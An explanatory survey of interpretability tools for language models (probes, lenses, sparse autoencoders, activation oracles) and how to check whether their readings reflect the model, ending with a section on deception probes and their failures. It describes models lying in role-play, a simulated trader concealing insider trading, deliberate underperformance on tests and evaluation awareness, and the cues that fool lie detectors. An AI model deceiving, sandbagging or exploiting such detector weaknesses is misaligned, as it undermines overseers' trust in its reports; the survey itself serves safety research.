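# How far to trust the trained tools that read the internals of AI models

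## What are these tools, and what would it take to check one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network computes an enormous number of intermediate values to get from the input text to each prediction. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those values to find out how a model arrives at its output.

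People cannot interpret the values unaided, so researchers build tools to translate them, and most of these tools are themselves trained with machine learning. Some are tiny classifiers, and others are full language models that describe another model's internal state in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a tool that writes such descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An auditor who acts on a description has to know whether it describes the model or only something the tool learned in its own training.

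### Activations and layers

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates a model's computation with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list at "Orleans" can include information from the list at "New". A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the list at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

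An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one adds to what it received, and a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes this out as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to:

activation after layer 12 = activation after layer 11 + attention output of layer 12 + MLP output of layer 12

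An activation is the token's original list of numbers plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It can carry much of the input text, along with whatever the model has computed about it. A layer can also add something that no later layer uses, so the sum may hold information that has no effect on the output.

Researchers can record every number in a model's activations, change any of them and run the model again, but the numbers are hard to interpret. An activation in a large model is thousands of numbers long, none of them is labeled, and a single number often rises in response to several concepts that seem unrelated (this is called polysemanticity). A concept such as refusing a request may instead correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers. To pick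 out such a pattern, researchers need a rule that turns activations into something a person can interpret, and they usually train one. A reading tool is a method with trained parameters that does this, and its output for a given activation is a reading.

### Four families of reading tool

A probe takes an activation and outputs a label or a probability, such as the probability that the sentence being processed is true. Researchers train it on activations they have already labelled, so they have to decide beforehand which property to look for. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as one of the method's basic limits.

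Lenses turn an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens, a guess at what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The original logit lens needs no training because it applies the model's final output step early. A tuned lens first passes the activation through a trained map. Researchers train a separate map for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, each with its own strength. It is trained to rebuild the activation from those few features. A person or another language model names each feature afterwards, based on the texts on which it is active, because nobody specifies what the features should mean.

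A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation in place of a word in its input and writes text about it. An activation oracle (AO) is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

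### Two scores

For tools that rebuild activations, the standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the tool's squared errors with the squared errors of someone who guesses the average activation every time:

FVE = 1 − (tool's average squared error ÷ average squared error of guessing the mean)

Suppose four activations are single numbers: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, a total of 20. If a tool rebuilds the four as 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, a total of 2, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Perfect rebuilding gives 1 and guessing the mean gives 0. A tool can have a high FVE and still miss something important. If what an auditor cares about accounts for a twentieth of the variance, a tool could lose it entirely and still reach 0.95.

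Detectors such as probes are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for lying gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest statements scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a lie with an honest statement, and the lie scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases, so an operator who wants an alarm still has to choose a threshold. If lies are rare, even a detector with an excellent AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

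### Where a reading can come from

Neither score shows where a tool got its information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question of which country a person called Alice comes from. A researcher gives the target model, the model under study, a text that mentions Alice. The researcher then passes an activation from that model to a verbalizer and asks the question. Suppose the verbalizer answers that Alice was born in Canada.

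The answer may come from the target model's state, as interpretability researchers hope. In that case, the target model learned about Alice in training, recalled her birthplace when it processed her name, and added it to the residual stream, where the verbalizer read it.

The answer may also come from the input text. Perhaps an earlier sentence gave Alice's birthplace as Toronto, and the verbalizer recovered that sentence from the activation and used it to answer. This shortcut is called text inversion. The answer is correct, but anyone with the text could have given it.

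The answer may instead come from the tool's own training. The target model may contain no information about Alice beyond her name. In that case, the verbalizer gets the name from the activation and adds the country itself, either because Alice appeared in its training data or because people with her surname are often Canadian.

The researcher sees the same sentence each time. The sources can also mix, as when the name comes from the activation and the country from the verbalizer. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" only if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Only the answer that draws on the target model's state can be privileged, and the researcher can't identify that answer by its wording.

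When an oracle is asked to name a word, its wrong answers are more informative than its right ones because they can often be traced to a source. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts these errors by origin. Some wrong words, such as "secret", appeared in the question put to the oracle. Others, such as "password", appeared in the text the target model was processing. Sorting errors this way requires knowing the correct word, and an auditor examining a new model doesn't know it.

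The problem is easy to see in verbalizers because they answer in sentences, but the other families have it too. A probe can memorise which words went with which label in its training data. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may do some of the later layers' computation itself. An SAE's features depend on what it was trained to reconstruct, and their names depend on the person or model that chose them.

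### Four kinds of claim

How much the source of a reading matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Readings support, or seem to support, four kinds of claims about a model: what its input contains, what can be decoded from its internals, what information it uses, and what it believes or intends.

An input claim is about the text that the target model was processing, for example that it mentions Alice. It is easy to check because the text is on file. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this at scale by having one language model extract the checkable claims from an NLA's descriptions and judge each against the original text. This catches confabulation, meaning fluent claims that nothing in the input or the activation supports. But nobody needs a reading tool to find out what the text says, so input claims serve mainly as a spot check. The check is limited because a tool could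 be accurate about the text and still wrong about the model.

A decodability claim is a claim that a tool can extract a piece of information, such as Alice's country, from an activation. A researcher can check this only by training a tool, trying it on fresh examples and comparing it with controls, and the result always depends on the tool. A powerful probe may succeed by computing the property itself from other information in the activation. A weak probe may miss information that is there, which is why Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

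A probe can decode information from a model's activations even when the model's own computation doesn't depend on that information. Belinkov attributes this to how probing works. Researchers train the model and the probe in two separate steps, and once they have the activations, the model's original task plays no further part. The probe's accuracy therefore shows what information the activations contain, but not whether later layers use it.

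Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sharpen the distinction with the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. In their example, a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. That association shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher intervenes by changing the activations and refusals go up, the result shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The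 top rung of the ladder concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with. Evidence from a lower rung cannot support a claim on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often make such claims anyway.

Claims about a model's beliefs go further still. In a typical example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an activation oracle about a model trained for the purpose: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model and compare how strongly the oracle favours each word. They ask the question with the options in both orders, to correct for any tendency to favour the last one. These are sensible precautions against the oracle's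 biases, but its answer is still not an observation of a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also study whether models suspect a test, concede that a model's underlying beliefs are "unobservable".

Researchers have not settled what must be true of an activation for it to count as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a person may learn about the world from information stored in a model without the states that store it being states of knowledge. On this view, a belief is a special kind of state, one whose standard of correctness is truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. What the tool decodes should be accurate in areas where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation are not both decoded as true.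 It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for cities as well as for arithmetic. And the model should use the representation, in the way that beliefs are used, to decide what to output.

The condition of use is the hardest to test, though testing it is simple for grammar. If we edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it used to predict "are". Herrmann and Levinstein explain that beliefs allow no such clean prediction, because behaviour also depends on goals. A truthful model and a deceptive one can both use the same true beliefs, but they will produce very different text. Claims about intentions are hard to test for a similar reason, since what a model does in pursuit of a goal depends on what it believes.

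### The available checks

Direct inspection works only for claims about the input, so all other claims need indirect tests. Six such tests are in common use, and each rules out some explanations of a reading but not others.

**Random labels and random models.** Two controls help researchers estimate how much of a tool's score comes from the tool itself. Belinkov describes one in which researchers assign labels to words at random and retrain the same probe, which can then succeed only by memorising. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called selectivity, and it is a better guide than raw accuracy. A probe that reached 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones would have shown very little about the model. The other control keeps the real labels but replaces the target model with a copy whose weights are random. The copy has learned nothing, but its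 activations still contain the input in scrambled form, so any success comes from the input and the tool. Neither control tests whether the model uses the information. Random labels also suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

**A baseline without activations.** The researcher gives the verbalizer the input text and the question but withholds the activation. If it does just as well, the test cannot show that the tool reads anything the target model added. Li and colleagues also use a more elaborate version, in which a separate model reconstructs the text from the activation and another model answers from the reconstruction alone. This measures how well a verbalizer could do through text inversion, that is, by recovering the input text from the activation. A strong baseline discredits the test but doesn't show that the tool fails, since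 the tool may have read the activation properly on a question that could be answered without it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes an evaluation of whether an oracle relies on information specific to the activation rather than on surface patterns in the tokens, and says that the need to control for text inversion is the main reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

**Planted behaviours.** Researchers can deliberately train a secret, habit or goal into a model, so they know in advance what a tool should find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) plant false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They also have a language model try to guess each quirk from the target model's ordinary output, because a quirk that is obvious there doesn't test whether a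 tool can read the model's internals. Li and colleagues plant facts about invented people, which a verbalizer cannot know from its own training. Planted behaviours are the closest thing the field has to an answer key, but they have two weaknesses. When a tool misses one, the tool may have failed, or the model may not represent the behaviour at the layer and token examined. Success may also not carry over to behaviours that arise on their own, since training a finished model on a narrow set of examples could make a habit unusually easy to detect.

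**Interventions on the activation** are the main evidence for claims that the model uses what a tool has found. In ablation, the researcher removes what the tool has found and lets the model continue running. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and a probe's property lies along the first. Ablation turns the activation into (0, 4). Steering instead adds to the first number, giving (5, 4), for example. If the output changes as the reading predicts, and an equally large push in a random direction has no such effect, then the model's behaviour depends on that part of the activation, at least on the prompts tested. A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. The edit can also go wrong, by leaving traces of the property behind or by damaging something next to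 it.

**Prediction of behaviour.** If a reading captures something real about a model, it should help people predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues define the benefit as the share of correct predictions that people make with the explanation minus the share they make without it, on examples they have not seen before. Both groups should see the input, because otherwise the reading may help only by telling people about the prompt. A reading that passes this test is useful, but it can still be wrong about the mechanism. For beliefs, researchers use a weaker form of the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues alter the situation in ways that should make a model more or less suspicious of being tested, for instance by rewriting prompts to be more realistic, and check whether the readings move in the expected direction. A reading that passes has tracked a change, but the test does not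 measure how strongly the model suspects that it is being tested.

**Agreement with an independent tool.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare NLA descriptions with the SAE features active on the same text, because two tools that learned in different ways are unlikely to produce the same false detail by chance. The value of this check depends on how independent the tools are and how specific the claim is. Both tools start from the same activation, and both may be picking up the input text. SAE features also tend to stand for broad concepts. A geography feature, for example, would be equally consistent with a reading that gives Alice's birthplace as Canada and one that gives it as France.

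## When a probe finds something, is it in the model or in the probe?

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For a property with several possible labels, such as a word's part of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as:

probabilities of the labels = softmax(Ah + b)

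Here h is the activation, A is a table with one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. The sum Ah + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. With only two labels, one row of weights is enough. If the activation is (3, 4), the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is 0, the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

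To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the target model and records the activations. An optimiser then adjusts A and b in small steps, raising the probability that the probe gives to the correct labels. The target model's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures accuracy on texts held back from the fitting. (The probe fits that version of the model, and further training can make it go stale.)

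Many researchers use a larger probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer between the activation and the labels. With enough hidden units and labelled examples, it can learn almost any rule that connects activations to labels, as long as the activations still identify the input. It could learn English grammar from the researcher's labels and then apply it to the activations of a model that has learned no grammar.

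### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured this effect in probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The words in their texts were labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "cat" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" counted as a past-tense verb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

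| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on real tags, but the large probe did nearly as well on random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did. On the harder task of finding the word that another word grammatically depends on, the large probe scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

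Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, hardly better than the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network. But its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied more on word identity in the first layer, where word identity was easier to recover.

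The control task also has weaknesses. It always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't encode random tags. An activation that identifies a word already contains what a probe needs to look up the word's tag, so some of the score on random tags may come from the model.

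A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took activations from the written reasoning of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained probes to predict which ones would lead to the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they had clearly found something besides position.

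### Information that was in the sentence all along

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a false choice to ask whether a model encodes a property or the probe has learned it. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which an activation reduces uncertainty about a label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label T before the activation R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For English parts of speech and BERT, another language model from 2018, the estimates were 3.61 bits before and 0.23 after. A bad probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty and so underestimates the information the activation carries about the label. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large.

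BERT computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed rule, so processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. It also loses no information, provided that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a safe assumption. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. By this argument, a perfect probe would do equally well on the raw text, and its accuracy would be evidence about English rather than about BERT.

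This concedes to the sceptics that high accuracy alone cannot show that a model has added anything to its input. A model can, however, change how easily a limited probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation but consider ease of extraction difficult to define and leave that task to others. Real probes measure ease of extraction whether or not researchers intend them to, as the team's own results illustrate. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information as a fixed list of numbers for each word, which ignores context. In practice, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, because the probes had limited data to learn from.

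*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to account for the probe's contribution. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise a long list therefore takes many bits to describe, even if it is accurate.

How easily a probe can extract information still matters. In the theorem's sense, Alice's name may already determine her country of birth, but a reader who has never heard of her can't get the country from the name. If a linear probe can decode the country from activations for people absent from its training data, but not from the text alone, then the target model has recalled the country. This result doesn't show whether the model then uses that information.

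### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting information from BERT's activations and checking whether it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the edit is:

new activation = h − (w · h)w

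A new probe can often still find the property in what remains, so they trained another probe and removed its directions too, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the true labels back and retrained the output step to see whether its accuracy recovered.

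A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. The prediction therefore did not depend on that information in the final layer, though BERT may have used it earlier. Removing the labels for names of people and places lowered prediction accuracy to 83%, compared with 93% for removing information at random. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy, but six data points could show only a very strong correlation.

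The largest effects came from syntax, and they are the hardest to trust. Elazar and colleagues erased dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, by removing 738 directions from activations 768 numbers long. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing random directions on that scale also lowered it to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE is similar but is proven to remove everything a linear probe could find. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets. BERT scored 94.1% before any removal.

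| Removal method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeat of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses syntax. The gentler methods do provide that evidence, because their random controls barely changed anything. But the effect is far smaller, with the removal of dependency labels causing a drop of 7 or 15 points, depending on the method, instead of 87.

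### Interventions that open a new route

An intervention can mislead by removing too much, or by changing behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the second problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a study of activation patching. This method copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. If a researcher copies from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Paris", the copied part seems to carry the location. Subspace patching copies only the component along a chosen direction.

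Their toy example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but it has no effect on the output because it is multiplied by 0. Changing the second would change the output, but it stays at 0 for every input.

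Running the network on 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching the third unit with its value from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But patching from the same run along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1, which is also 5. This patch used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to change the second unit, which is normally 0. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

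Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed some milk to somebody, and it has to supply the name "Mary". They trained a direction inside one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. The patch cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, whether or not they removed the equivalent part.

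In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the toy network's third unit fails the stripping test, because part of its direction cancels out in the output, and patching without that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 Small changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on another model, comparable interventions succeeded about 85% of the time.

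The first objection shows that the stripping test alone cannot prove an illusion, but it does not explain the whole-layer result. Replacing the toy network's entire hidden layer changes its output to 5, whereas replacing the entire MLP layer in GPT-2 Small did nothing to swap the names. Either the layer wasn't passing on the order of the names, or it contained two signals that always cancelled, a possibility Makelov and colleagues find implausible. The second objection is weaker against their experiment on facts, where patches along trained directions did change the model's answers and the effect again vanished with stripping and with whole-layer patching. When a direction inside a component has an effect, it is therefore worth patching the whole component too.

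### How reliable are the edits?

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scored six editing methods on BERT. The model had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", and each method was meant to change or erase the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". Separately trained probes then checked the edited activation to see whether the subject's number had changed as intended (completeness) and whether the number of the other noun, "keys", had stayed the same (selectivity, which here does not involve random labels). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low.

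No method was reliable in every layer. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.46, while AlterRep, which uses the same probes to flip a property instead of erasing it, scored 0.83. The comparison may be unfair to erasure, because every English noun has a grammatical number and the checking probes were never trained on activations without one.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 on Llama and 0.49 on Pythia. Two methods that follow a probe's gradient, meaning the direction in which its answer changes fastest, scored lower than AlterRep on Llama, at 0.42 and 0.47, but higher on Pythia, at 0.61 each. So the same probe-guided method can work tolerably on one model and badly on another.

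Their own method did best, at 0.87 and 0.89. It pushes the activation directly towards one verb form and away from the other, without using a probe to make the edit, so it controls the verb well but is a poor test of what the model uses. In the final layer, where they applied it, a push towards "are" and away from "is" favours "are" whether or not the model had been relying on a representation of plurality. The scores also come from probes, so they are open to the same doubts that the interventions were supposed to settle. Verb agreement is also an easy case, because grammar determines which word should change. Researchers have no such rule for a probe that is supposed to detect lies.

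## Do deception probes detect deception?

Most lie detectors for language models are probes trained on replies that researchers have labelled honest or deceptive. In most of this research, a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model can do this with true statements by leaving something out. Writing false dialogue for a villain doesn't count, because the model isn't deceiving anyone. Researchers can't directly check what a model believes or wants, so they have to get their labels indirectly.

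### Where the labels come from

The best-known method for training a deception probe labels a reply by the instruction that came before it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The target model processes the same statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement might begin "The blue whale is the". Researchers record the activations but leave out the last five tokens, so the probe can't learn from whether the finished claim is true. They then fit the probe to predict which instruction the model received.

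Another training method uses no instructions, only simple statements about cities or Spanish vocabulary, labelled true or false. The probe learns to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activation at the end of each statement.

A newer way of training probes adds a follow-up question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tell a model to be honest, to lie and then admit it, or to lie and then deny it. They ask the model which country a famous city is in, then ask whether it lied, and train the probe on the activation at its "yes" or "no".

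Each recipe also trains the probe on features that merely accompany lying. In the instruction recipe, the word "deceptive" appears before every deceptive example and no honest one. False statements about cities are also unlikely, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect unlikely text.

In an early objection of this kind, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes others had trained on true and false statements misclassified negated versions of those statements. The instruction recipe seemed to avoid this problem. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's team used it to get AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios very unlike the training data. In one, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, models deliberately underperform on tests.

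Part of that early success did not replicate. Goldowsky-Dill's team had reported that their probe caught 96% of a set of role-play lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the alarm threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

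### Testing for the wrong cues

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough search for such cues so far. It tested eight earlier probes on role-play. The researchers gave three models system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Each of the 15 characters answered about 100 questions on which the character is wrong. The models also answered these questions in their ordinary role as assistants, giving 8,916 replies in all.

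Most of the probes separated the true replies from the false ones fairly well. But every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. The team therefore placed both replies after the character prompt and ran the probes again.

They also built three tests in which a cue the probe may rely on points to the wrong answer. In the compliance test, the instruction is to write the answer to a sum in square brackets. The probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The belief test describes a character who privately believes something false. The table gives AUROCs for Llama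 3.3 70B, and each probe's label describes how it was trained.

| Training recipe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
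| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks the cases backwards. The probe in the fifth row, which has the largest training set, rated the wrong sum as more truthful almost every time. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on compliance, and it ranked the original role-play replies backwards, with an AUROC of 0.196. These probes seem to have learned to detect replies that break a rule, which works for detecting deception as long as the broken rule is to be honest.

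The role-play failures are more open to dispute. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round, a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should classify the statement as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by what the model says as a default assistant, arguing that users receive the same false content whatever the reason for it. This definition suits a misinformation filter better than a detector of intent. The compliance result doesn't depend on this definition, because the test involves no character who believes the sum is 11.

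They trained their own probe on true and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In those questions, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is unlikely. The probe's perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on role-play with a shared prompt is a real improvement. Other cues probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

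A probe's performance also depends heavily on the wording of its training instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The figures would also fit a less favorable explanation, that each probe mainly detects something close to its own instruction.

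Building a more elaborate probe doesn't solve this. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared six types of probe on four sets of lies by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The types included some that combine activation values in non-linear ways, and the average AUROCs ran from 0.41 to 0.48. Yet a simple probe trained on half of each set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations for lies and honest replies did differ within each set, but the probes trained on other data had learned a different distinction. (A probe trained within a set can also pick up cues peculiar to that set, so 0.93 is a ceiling and not an estimate of how well a lie detector would work.)

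### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the lies in these datasets were written on request. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, show how much this can hide about a detector's performance. To build a detector for use during training, they used scenarios in which an AI assistant has information it might conceal. The detector's overall AUROC was 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B.

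Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive replies, and 271 of the smaller model's 2,979, came without an instruction to deceive, so the overall score barely reflects how well the detector does on them. When the team paired each of these replies with the truthful reply to the same scenario, the chance that the detector scored the deceptive one higher was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the training data. For instructed lies, it was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

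The team doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether his community's donation shipments are safe, and an audit has found that explosives got through the checks. The reply labeled deceptive discloses this finding in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so it is hard to call it a missed lie. The detector's scores for the two replies differ by less than 0.01. Some of the gap must come from doubtful labels, though other replies in the set mislead more clearly, by omission or euphemism.

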